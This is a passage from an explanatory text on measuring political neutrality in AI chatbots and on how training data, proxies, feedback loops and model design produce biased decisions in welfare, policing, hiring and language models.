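The rule can give odd results when there are few answers to choose from. If the only two candidates score (0.85, 0.70) and (0.60, 0.71), neither is better for both sides, so both survive the first step. The second step then picks (0.60, 0.71) because its gap is 0.11 rather than 0.15, which lowers one side's score by 0.25 to raise the other's by 0.01. Choosing the answer with the higher minimum score would avoid this. Stray and colleagues note that the two methods agree whenever an answer that survives the first step has exactly equal scores, and switching between them made little difference to their results.

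They justify the rule on the grounds that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both sides, as a mediator must. The rule is therefore a standard of effect, measured by people's approval rather than, for example, how they vote.

### What 7,434 Americans approved of

To test the rule, the researchers picked 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and deportation. They sorted participants by their position on each issue instead of by party. This mattered because most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others.

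For each issue, the researchers collected ten questions, nearly all from posts on the discussion site Reddit. Some were neutral ("What are your opinions on gun control?") and others loaded ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?"). Five models each wrote a "default" answer to every question, in about 150 words and with no instructions about viewpoint. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended with a paragraph on the trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers in all.

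Participants each read four answers without knowing which model wrote them and rated seven statements about each answer, giving 208,152 ratings in total. The main results use ratings of the statement "I approve of this AI response", scored as 0 for "strongly disagree", 0.5 for "neither agree nor disagree", 0.75 for "agree" and 1 for "strongly agree".

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it won |
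| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Conservative argument (GPT-5.4) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Liberal argument (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

The balanced answers had an average gap of only one point. Each side rated them about six points lower than an argument for its own view, though the drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Agreement that the answer was "fair" fell by 2% at most, so people often recognised a fair answer even when they would have preferred a partisan one. Some participants rejected the whole exercise, including one who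 wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

An average of 0.68 is a little below "agree", which suggests that people accepted the balanced answers more than they loved them. But every issue had at least one type of answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The drawbacks of pluralism that Fisher and colleagues predicted were also fairly small here. Participants praised clarity less often when they liked a balanced answer than when they liked a default one (72% against 82%), but they strongly disliked only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of default ones. The 150-word limit probably helped, since it left no room for a long list of views.

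The default answers of four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives, and GPT-5.4 had the widest gap, at 12 points. General distrust of AI among conservatives cannot explain most of that gap, because conservatives and liberals rated the balanced answers almost equally. The lean also varied by issue, and most models' default answers did better with the conservative side on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Grok's gap was only one point, but its answers reached the frontier on just one of the 20 issues. Its default answers are close to a real example of answer D, since both sides on average preferred the balanced answers.

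These results are more reliable when averaged across issues than for any single issue. Each type of answer received about 190 approval ratings per issue, roughly 95 from each side, so a gap of a few points on one issue could easily be chance. A single answer received only about 19 ratings, too few to identify the best reply to a particular question. Participants were also judging replies to somebody else's question. A person who has just typed an angry question might have less patience with a balanced reply, and approval was already lower for loaded questions.

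The figures on defaults describe models that now have successors. Anthropic, for example, has since released Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* rates Fable 5.1 as the most capable public model at its release. The finding about balanced answers should remain accurate longer, because it depends mainly on how people react to hearing both sides.

### Truth, sides and minority rights

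Stray and colleagues tried their rule only in the United States, on questions that depend mainly on values and have two recognised sides. They would like to see it tried elsewhere, and nothing in the definition is specific to that country. But models' answers vary between languages, so a model that satisfies both sides in English might not do so in Spanish.

Both sides can also approve of a false answer. The researchers expect the rule to favour accurate answers, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. This is plausible when each side knows the other's weak points, but not when both sides share a mistake. If everyone in Samira's city believes that 20% of benefit claims are fraudulent, when the real figure is 5%, nobody will object to an answer that repeats the false number. The researchers leave the effect on accuracy to future work. They add that most disputes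 about facts are really about which sources to trust, which may be true of many political arguments but doesn't apply to a number that inspectors can check.

Deciding who counts as a side is harder. Stray suggests that a position should count if many people hold it, or perhaps if it matters to many people, and thinks that three to five groups may be the practical limit. He worries that somebody could manipulate a model by planting text that makes a rare view look common. Stray and colleagues mention a method for choosing sides from survey data. It guarantees representation to any group that broadly agrees and makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. With five sides, the threshold is 20%. A group that makes up 2% of the population would need 50 sides to be certain of a place, which would make the answer too long to read.

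An answer can win approval from both sides while denying a small group its rights. Suppose a chatbot's answer on welfare fraud recommends extra checks for people born abroad, and everyone on both sides rates it 0.65. If people born abroad make up 5% of each side and rate it 0.10 instead, each side's average falls only to 0.62, and the gap between the sides is still zero.

Stray and colleagues consider a related objection, that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality between them. They reply first that equal approval helps minorities because it gives a small side as much weight as a large one. They add that favouring one side, even the weaker, would drive the other to a different source of information, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. The first reply is a good one when the minority is one of the sides, as might happen in a dispute over a minority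 language. It fails in the welfare example, where the people affected are scattered across both sides.

They also accept that some positions, such as incitement to violence, should be excluded, but approval scores cannot determine which ones. Fisher and colleagues set such a limit when they decided that a model should answer questions about universal rights directly. A developer could combine the two approaches by excluding answers that deny some group equal rights and using approval to choose among the rest.

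### Tests by AI companies

Companies measure political neutrality more cheaply, without asking the public. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, where each pair approaches a topic from opposite political sides. One request might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures:

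- Even-handedness, meaning that both requests get similarly deep, helpful and well-supported answers.
- Opposing perspectives, meaning that an answer acknowledges the other side's case.
- Refusals.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 had the highest score for opposing perspectives, but it acknowledged the other side in only 46% of its answers. A model can therefore score well on even-handedness by being equally one-sided in both directions. It might write a good essay for whoever asks and still lean when someone asks it directly whether abortion should be legal. This may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored so well on this test while a later Gemini model had a seven-point gap with human judges.

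Because a Claude model was grading Claude's competitors, Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The Claude models ran with their usual background instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any, and Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably change the results. Differences of a few points between companies' scores therefore mean little.

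In April 2026 Anthropic reported political neutrality scores of 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7. It also reported that Fable 5, the related Mythos 5, and Sonnet 5 performed similarly to earlier models on prompts about "bias and integrity". Scores this close to the maximum can no longer be used to distinguish between the company's models.

OpenAI and Meta have their own tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI said in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models. OpenAI's test sorts questions by political direction and by how loaded they are. Stray and colleagues borrowed that scheme for their own study, citing a version of the test from March 2026. Meta published its results in its 2025 announcement of Llama 4. Stray and colleagues object that all three companies measure only the American divide between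 liberals and conservatives, use no human judges and never properly define "bias" or "neutral". They also call the methods opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic because it released its prompts and grading instructions.

### The US government's neutrality requirement

American companies also have a commercial reason to publish such tests. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump's executive order of July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A supplier that breaks these terms and does not correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for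 removing the model.

One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images. If the order's explanation is right, this is a clear case of what Phillips-Brown calls overriding a system's aim, because an outside value made the picture less accurate. But the order also counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI. Researchers can study whether employers unintentionally treat applicants differently, so a model that accurately reported their findings might satisfy the first principle and still seem to an official to breach the second. DEI at work was also one of the 20 issues in Stray and colleagues' study, with people on both sides. Calling one side's view a dogma in a definition of neutrality means taking a position on that issue. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* also asks what freedom from such dogmas would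 mean in practice.

The requirement forbids developers only from intentionally building in partisan judgements, so an accidental lean from the training data may not violate it. It also makes an exception for intentional judgements that users can readily find out about, which is close to what Fisher and colleagues call transparency.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 2025 memo from the White House budget office, explains how to apply the order. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. The memo's example is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics, which is also the method Anthropic uses. The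 memo sets no pass mark for these tests. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have applied this in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) set out both principles in a letter on purchasing in May. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that on 20 October the Pentagon sent out model contract language that its branches can adapt. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, relaxed its contract clause. MeriTalk reported that an earlier draft would have let officials suspend a system that failed the requirements. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the version issued in autumn 2026 drops most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity.

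That clause still reserves the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that those words could mean very different things to different people. Approval scores from both sides would give officials something more definite to check. They would then have to object both to answers on school vouchers that please conservatives more and to answers on abortion that please liberals more.

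## How training data lead to unequal decisions

Approval ratings can show that a model is biased, but not why. The cause matters because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves because the original data had too few women. Her co-worker, who is hiring laboratory technicians, has a model that rarely rates women as suitable. He also adds more women to his data, but nothing changes, because his labels were ratings by people who had marked women down and the new records came with the same kind of ratings.

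The 2021 version of that paper lists seven sources of harm. An earlier list, for employers, comes from *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a 2016 law review article. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), which summarised the article for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission before it was published, mentions that a prejudiced employer could use a program to hide deliberate discrimination. It treats this as a lesser concern, because discrimination is already so hard to prove that such an employer would gain little by hiding it this way. None of the routes below requires anyone to intend harm.

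### Too few examples

Suppose 95% of a system's cases come from one group, for which it is wrong 2% of the time, and 5% come from another, for which it is wrong 30% of the time. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

In every 10,000 cases, the system makes 340 errors, and 150 of them affect the 500 people in the smaller group. A developer who looks only at the overall accuracy of 96.6% will be pleased with it and miss this disparity.

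Data collection can leave a system with too few examples of some groups or places. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, and only 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a study in which a system trained on ImageNet did much worse at recognising some subjects, such as a bridegroom, in photographs from Pakistan or India. Stinson describes Street Bump, a phone app that reported bumps in the road so that a city could decide where to make repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so more reports came from there. Even a perfectly representative sample may include too few members of a small group for the system to learn from. If 5% of patients are pregnant, for example, only 5% of the sample will be.

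An auditor can detect the problem by calculating error rates for each group separately, provided the test data include enough people from each. In a test of 1,000 cases, the smaller group would have only 50. If the system got 15 of those wrong, the measured error rate would be 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from a little under 20% to more than 40%. The other sign, which the medical researcher saw, is that errors fall as more examples from the group are added. Collecting those examples costs money, and Barocas and Selbst ask whether that cost can justify giving marginalised groups a less accurate assessment.

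### Labels that depend on whom inspectors check

In Samira's city, inspectors opened 40% of the files of applicants from abroad and 10% of the others, so a system trained on the records learns a fourfold difference in fraud that probably does not exist. More records of the same kind would show the same gap.

The sign is in the files that inspectors opened, where the fraud rate was the same in both groups. When the records differ between groups but the share of checks that find something does not, unequal checking is the likely reason. An analyst can then correct the records by dividing each group's 40 recorded frauds by the chance of a check. That gives 40 / 0.4 = 100 among the 2,000 applicants from abroad and 40 / 0.1 = 400 among the 8,000 others, which is 5% of each group. (Amsterdam tried reweighting the training data of a real welfare model.)

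Both the test and the correction work only if inspectors chose files at random within each group. If they had opened the 800 most suspicious files among the other applicants, they might have found 120 frauds, a rate of 15%, which would make this group look three times as dishonest as applicants from abroad. The safest check is for inspectors to open a small random sample of files from every group, whatever the scores.

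Human judgements can skew labels as well. Barocas and Selbst point out that if an employer has consistently rejected applicants from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a program trained on those decisions can learn to reject them too. An auditor would look for people with the same measured performance but different labels, such as two technicians who make equally few errors but get ratings of 4 and 3 from the same supervisor.

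### Labels that measure something else

A hospital may want to know who has a condition, but its files record only who received a diagnosis. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have the condition, and doctors diagnose 80 in the first group and 50 in the second. A program that predicts these diagnoses perfectly makes no errors when checked against the files, but it misses 20 ill people in the first group and 50 in the second. Suresh and Guttag note that doctors underdiagnose some groups more than others, with differences by sex and race in conditions that require doctors to assess pain.

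A system can make unequal decisions because someone chose the wrong thing for it to predict, even if the records are carefully kept. An American health program made this mistake when it used the cost of patients' past care as a proxy for how ill they were. To notice the mistake, an auditor needs evidence from outside the training data. For example, doctors could examine a random sample of patients with the same score. If those in one group are sicker, the label is measuring something other than illness.

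For some purposes, no correct label exists, because a term like "good employee" can be defined in several reasonable ways. Barocas and Selbst argue that each definition may affect protected groups differently. They conclude that an employer must consider those effects when choosing the definition, because they are hard to avoid later.

### Why deleting a characteristic is not enough

Many organisations respond to the risk of discrimination by deleting sensitive attributes, such as race, from their data. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* says that most American systems do not "see" race, but only in the sense that their programmers usually leave it out of the inputs.

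Other columns often contain the same information, in what *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) calls "redundant encodings". Suppose that 1,500 of the 10,000 applicants in Samira's city live in one eastern district, and 1,200 of those 1,500 came from abroad. A program that isn't given country of birth but flags everyone in that district will flag 60% of applicants from abroad (1,200 of 2,000) and under 4% of the others (300 of 8,000).

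Several weak clues can also combine into a strong one. One applicant in five came from abroad, so the odds that any given applicant did are 1 to 4. Suppose that a certain kind of surname, employer and tenancy are each three times as common among applicants from abroad as among the rest, and are otherwise unrelated. The odds for someone with all three are 27 to 4, a probability of 87%. The program picks up these clues because they are associated with the label "fraud found", and it doesn't need to work out where anyone was born.

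The amount of information that remains varies between datasets. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* found that further health records added little to what patients' names and locations already revealed about their race, and that estimates of race remained quite noisy. This is good evidence that a detailed file does not always reveal everything. It is less reassuring for Samira, because a welfare office always has names and addresses.

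An auditor can look for proxies by training a second program to predict the deleted characteristic from the remaining columns. If it does much better than guessing, those columns still contain information about the characteristic, although this does not prove that the scoring program uses it. The auditor needs the characteristic to run this test, and even to calculate that the city flags 12% of one group and 3% of the other. Erasing country of birth from all the city's files therefore makes the problem harder to find without solving it. The city could instead keep the column in a separate file that is available to auditors but not to the scoring program.

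Deleting sensitive information from data sometimes reduces bias. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* reports that removing gendered language from clinical notes reduced gender bias in medical classifiers without making them less accurate.

The most difficult proxies are those that predict the real outcome well. Evolv, a company that helped employers reduce staff turnover, found that commuting distance was one of the best predictors of who would quit. It dropped the measure because distance can be closely related to race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst call such models "too good" and see no obvious way to determine how strong a useful factor's link to a protected group must be before it becomes worrying. More data would only increase confidence in the prediction. A European court would have to treat the acceptable strength of the link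 to a protected group as a question of proportionality.

A city might also use country of birth during training to even out the results, then withhold it from the finished program. The program could then favour only people whose other details resemble those of immigrants. It would help a locally born tenant in the eastern district but not an immigrant in a western suburb.

### One rule for people with different patterns

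A program can give one group the wrong scores even when every label in its training data is correct. Suppose 1,000 applicants have gaps in their earnings. Of the 900 with office jobs, 180 committed fraud (20%), and of the 100 seasonal farm workers, 2 did (2%). A program trained on data that records the gap but not the job learns the combined rate, 182 in 1,000, or 18.2%. It then gives seasonal workers a score about nine times their real risk.

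Developers introduce what Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias when they build a single model for everybody. The bias shows up as poor calibration. Among people with a score of 18%, the real rate is 20% in one group and 2% in the other. More records would not change that, but recording each person's occupation would. In Chicago, researchers studying tweets by gang-involved young people hired experts from the community to interpret them. Some phrases that would have seemed aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper, a fact that a general model trained on all of Twitter would probably have missed.

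Deleting a characteristic such as sex from the data can do harm. If a drug affects women and men differently, as Ambien does, a program that has no data on a patient's sex may recommend the wrong dose for one sex.

### Feedback loops

In the examples so far, the records stay the same once the system is running. When the system's decisions determine what people record next, the new records can perpetuate an old error.

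Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police have recorded 60 crimes in the north and 40 in the south because they used to patrol the north more. From now on, they record only crimes that patrols discover, and a patrol is equally likely to discover one in either district. What happens next depends on how the police assign patrols.

| Patrols go | Records after 100 more discoveries | Records after 1,000 more discoveries |
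| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to the records | 120 and 80 on average (60% north) | 660 and 440 on average (60% north) |
| Always to the district with more records | 160 and 40 (80% north) | 1,060 and 40 (96% north) |
| Equally to both | 110 and 90 (55% north) | 560 and 540 (51% north) |

The proportional rule does not widen the gap on average, but it never closes it either, even though the rule sounds fair. If 60% of the patrols go to one area, police make 60% of their crime discoveries there, which seems to confirm the old records.

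*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) brought this problem to wide attention with a study of PredPol, an American program that forecasts which small areas of a city will have the most crime. Lum and Isaac used a national health survey to estimate drug use across Oakland, California, and found it fairly even. But the police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. They then assumed that patrols would discover 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and added those discoveries to the data. The program's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already targeted.

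The study was a simulation, and the investigative newsroom The Markup (2021) points out that it did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Some readers also asked whether the result still applied, since PredPol learns from crime reports and not arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the data were a version of the Oakland police's crime reports. A more serious limitation is the choice of drug crime. Drug users rarely report themselves, so the records depend heavily on where the police look, whereas burglary victims have a reason to call the police.

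### The mathematics of the loop

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the simulation with an urn. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in one district and a black ball for each in the other. Every day the police draw a ball to decide where to patrol. They then put the ball back, adding another of the same colour if they discover a crime there.

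When crime is equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends partly on chance. This long-run share follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. With 60 red and 40 black balls, it averages 60%, and in about 95% of runs it ends between 50% and 70%. With 6 and 4, the range is roughly 30% to 86%, so a few early discoveries can determine the long-run share.

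A small real difference in crime between districts makes the outcome worse. If a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the urn model ends up sending every patrol to the second district, whatever the starting numbers. Each ball for that district adds new balls slightly faster, and the advantage compounds. When Ensign and colleagues compared the two busiest areas in the Oakland data, the busiest should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation gave it 100%.

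Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because people can report crimes where there are no patrols. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula puts the busiest area's share at about 60%, only three points too high. If crime is equal across areas, reports eventually bring the 60/40 split back to an equal one. Reports remove most of the error in the urn model, but Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports cannot remove all of it. When they simulated PredPol itself, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

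All of this assumes that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes. If two districts each have 100 crimes, but residents report 60 in the district where they trust the police more and 30 in the other, the records will show twice as much crime in the first. Akpinar and others simulated this for Bogotá and found that the program predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom report. Those districts may get too little protection, which is different from the harm of too many patrols.

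Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discoveries. If 60% of patrols go north and 40% go south, the police keep 40% of the crimes they discover in the north and 60% of those they discover in the south. Sixty discoveries in the north and 40 in the south then become 24 in each. An auditor can look for the loop similarly, by dividing discoveries by hours on patrol. Sixty crimes in 600 hours and 40 in 400 are both one crime per 10 hours.

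### Evidence from real and simulated patrols

Brantingham and others ran a randomised trial, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, in which human analysts chose the areas to patrol on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. They found no significant difference between the two in the racial pattern of arrests. This is evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts in that respect. But analysts who learned from the same records could share its bias, and the trial did not examine the long-term effects of retraining the algorithm on its own results.

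*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) studied an American police force that serves over a million people. PredPol gave its officers maps on which boxes, 500 feet on each side, marked where it forecast crime. In November 2019 the force added burglaries to the crimes used for the forecasts, which changed the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare the boxes officers received with similar ones they would have received under the old settings. The patrols prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes, but they also widened racial gaps in arrests. For serious violence, the gap widened because arrests of white people fell. There was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose.

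These results complicate the urn model, in which a patrol can only add to the records. As Jabri argues, the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes go into the forecast. If patrols deter burglars, burglary records fall and the program sends fewer patrols, but if patrols discover traffic or drug offences, those records rise and it sends more.

The alternative to a predictive program is often a simpler map of past crimes, which can have the same problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using PredPol's method and two versions of such maps. Feedback affected both approaches. On average, PredPol detected the most crime in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest gap in police numbers between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. Semsar and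 colleagues warn that it could do worse over a longer period because its bias grew faster. In some scenarios, the feedback loop moved patrols towards white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the pattern in Oakland.

The Baltimore simulation treats the crimes in police records as the crimes that actually occurred. It can therefore show how a feedback loop develops after the simulation starts, but not how skewed the records already were, which was the main finding in Oakland. The loop's direction in one city is therefore a poor guide to its direction in another.

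### From web text to chatbot

Developers build a language model in stages, and bias can enter or grow at each one. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. The label is whatever word the writer used next, so the model learns common associations whether or not they are fair. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, which arises even if the sample is perfect. They cite a study of an older technique for representing words as numbers. It found that representations learned from a given decade's text reflected that decade's stereotypes.

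Before training, developers filter the text, sometimes by deleting every page that contains a word from a list of obscene terms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pages concern gay people's health, and the filter deletes 40% of those but only 2% of the rest. The subject's share of the pages falls from 2% to 1.2%. Dodge and others reported in 2021 that filters of this kind removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. An auditor can detect this loss by comparing the pages before and after filtering, if the developer has kept both sets.

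Next, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce answers that score well. Say that 80% of raters prefer blunt advice and 20%, mostly from one culture, prefer tactful advice. A program that learns to predict the ratings will score blunt advice higher. A chatbot trained to get the highest possible score will then always be blunt, and the minority's preference will disappear from its answers. Developers usually limit how much this training can change a model, which preserves some variety. Readers preferred GPT-4o's story morals to human ones even though the model's varied less, which suggests how popular answers can crowd out others. *Bias in the Machine?* cites a finding by Degelin and others that fine-tuning, the training that follows the first stage, can intensify bias, so unbalanced data alone do not explain it.

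Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. Suppose that 70% of sentences about engineers in human text use "he". Chatbots often favour likely words over unlikely ones, and one common setting has the effect of squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1:

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84

The chatbot writes "he" 84% of the time. A new model that learns only from this text and uses the same setting will write it 97% of the time. If half of each new model's training text comes from people, the share of "he" in the training text levels off at about 83%. This feedback loop is much like the one in policing, and human text dampens it as residents' reports do there.

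The stages are hard to tell apart in a finished product. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment in which Rickman took 617 real records of people in long-term care, changed only the words that indicated sex, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively for men but wrote about emotional sensitivity and anxiety for women. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this gap. The result shows that such a gap is avoidable, and the article attributes the gap to one model's training choices. But the two companies also used different data, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the data from those of later training. A researcher would need copies of one model from before and after each stage to do that, and companies rarely publish these for their leading models.

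### Is the bias in the data or in the design?

In June 2020, people shared an image in which a program for sharpening blurry photographs had turned Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased" and that the same program trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, was his best-known opponent in the argument that followed. A design can disadvantage a group even when the data are complete and accurate, so LeCun's view is wrong as a general claim, although he was probably right about that program.

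Stinson gives an example from clustering, a technique that sorts data points around a few centres. We can adapt it to welfare offices. Suppose 100 claimants live at the start of a straight road, 100 live 10 km along it and 5 live 20 km along it. The city can open two offices. To minimise the total distance people travel, it would put them at 0 and 10 km. The total is then 50 km, all travelled by the five people at the far end. To make the longest journey as short as possible, the city can put the offices at 0 and 15 km. Nobody then travels more than 5 km, but the total rises to 525 km. The data are the same in both cases, but the objectives differ. Minimising a program's average error favours the majority in a similar way.

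When the UK cancelled its A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the authorities used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades. It relied so heavily on each school's past results that students could not get the top grade if no one at their school had ever got it. Stinson argues that the data were not to blame, because they included every school's results. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which making a model more compact, or training it to protect people's privacy, increased its errors on rare kinds of example.

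Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* that improving a model's design can be less burdensome than collecting more data. Rebalancing the data works only if developers know which characteristics are causing the problem and have complete labels for them and all their proxies. Developers rarely meet these conditions. In a welfare file, for example, it would be hard to find every proxy for ethnicity.

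The dispute over whether data or design is responsible is partly about words, since deciding what to record as "fraud" is a design choice that later looks like a fact about the data. It is more useful to change one while holding the other fixed. The design contributes to the gap between groups if the gap changes when a developer trains a different design on the same data, and the data contribute if it changes when she trains the same design on corrected labels. Both may contribute in the same system.

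Better data would fix the heart-attack model, and better labels would fix the fourfold difference in fraud. The city would still have to choose an objective for its offices. Accurate data also cannot remove real differences, such as irregular earnings caused by employers' discrimination, and better data cannot prevent misuse. Courts have used scores designed to predict reoffending to help decide the length of sentences, and making those scores more accurate would not make them suitable for that purpose.

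## Controlled tests with matched applicants and photographs

An auditor can look for unequal treatment without seeing a system's training data or design by submitting two cases that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect, and comparing the results. Any difference too large to be chance must come from that sign. Economists used this paired test on human employers first. In the early 2000s, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tests language models in the role of employer.

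### Ratios and chance

Suppose a program reads the same 100 CVs twice, and offers 50 interviews when they carry English names and 40 when they carry Arabic names. The selection-rate ratio is 40% / 50% = 0.8, which is the limit under the American four-fifths rule. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, callback rates were roughly 9.7% and 6.5%, a ratio of 0.67.

Whether a difference of ten interviews could be luck depends on the individual pairs. A pair in which both versions get an interview, or neither does, contains no evidence about names. What matters is b, the number of pairs in which only the English name gets an interview, and c, the number in which only the Arabic name does. Gao and colleagues use a standard formula, McNemar's test:

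χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference, chance would push this above 3.84 only about one time in twenty. Two programs with the same ratio of 0.8 can give very different values:

| | Both invited | Only English name (b) | Only Arabic name (c) | χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent program | 38 | 12 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Erratic program | 20 | 30 | 20 | 1.6 |

The consistent program almost always favours the English name when the name affects its decision. The erratic one sometimes favours the English name and sometimes the other, and its ten-interview gap could easily be due to chance.

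Names are an imperfect sign of ethnicity. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names also convey education, income and citizenship. A gap in results between two sets of names may therefore partly reflect a preference for applicants who seem better off. Using many names for each group helps unless class and ethnicity go together in most of them.

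Paired tests are also much better at detecting direct discrimination than indirect discrimination, which can work through other information, such as a postcode. If an auditor submitted Samira's file twice and changed only her surname, a program that relied on her postcode but never read surnames would give her 82 both times and pass the test. The auditor could change the postcode instead, but the city might reply that this altered a legitimate fact about the claim.

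### Dialect in older language models

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, varied the dialect of a text without mentioning race. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They gave the texts to 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and measured which words each model was likely to use to describe the writer. A comparison of unmatched tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

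The models linked the dialect with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures are evidence that dialect affects a model's judgements, but they don't estimate how many people it would harm, because real courts don't convict people on the basis of a tweet alone.

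Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could explain the results. When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human ratings, gave much more positive responses than its predecessor GPT-3 when race was explicit, but its responses to the dialect were not significantly better. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that the prejudice comes from web text, including parodies of the dialect, and that the ratings contained nothing to correct it. That is plausible, but testing a model's answers cannot show which training data produced them.

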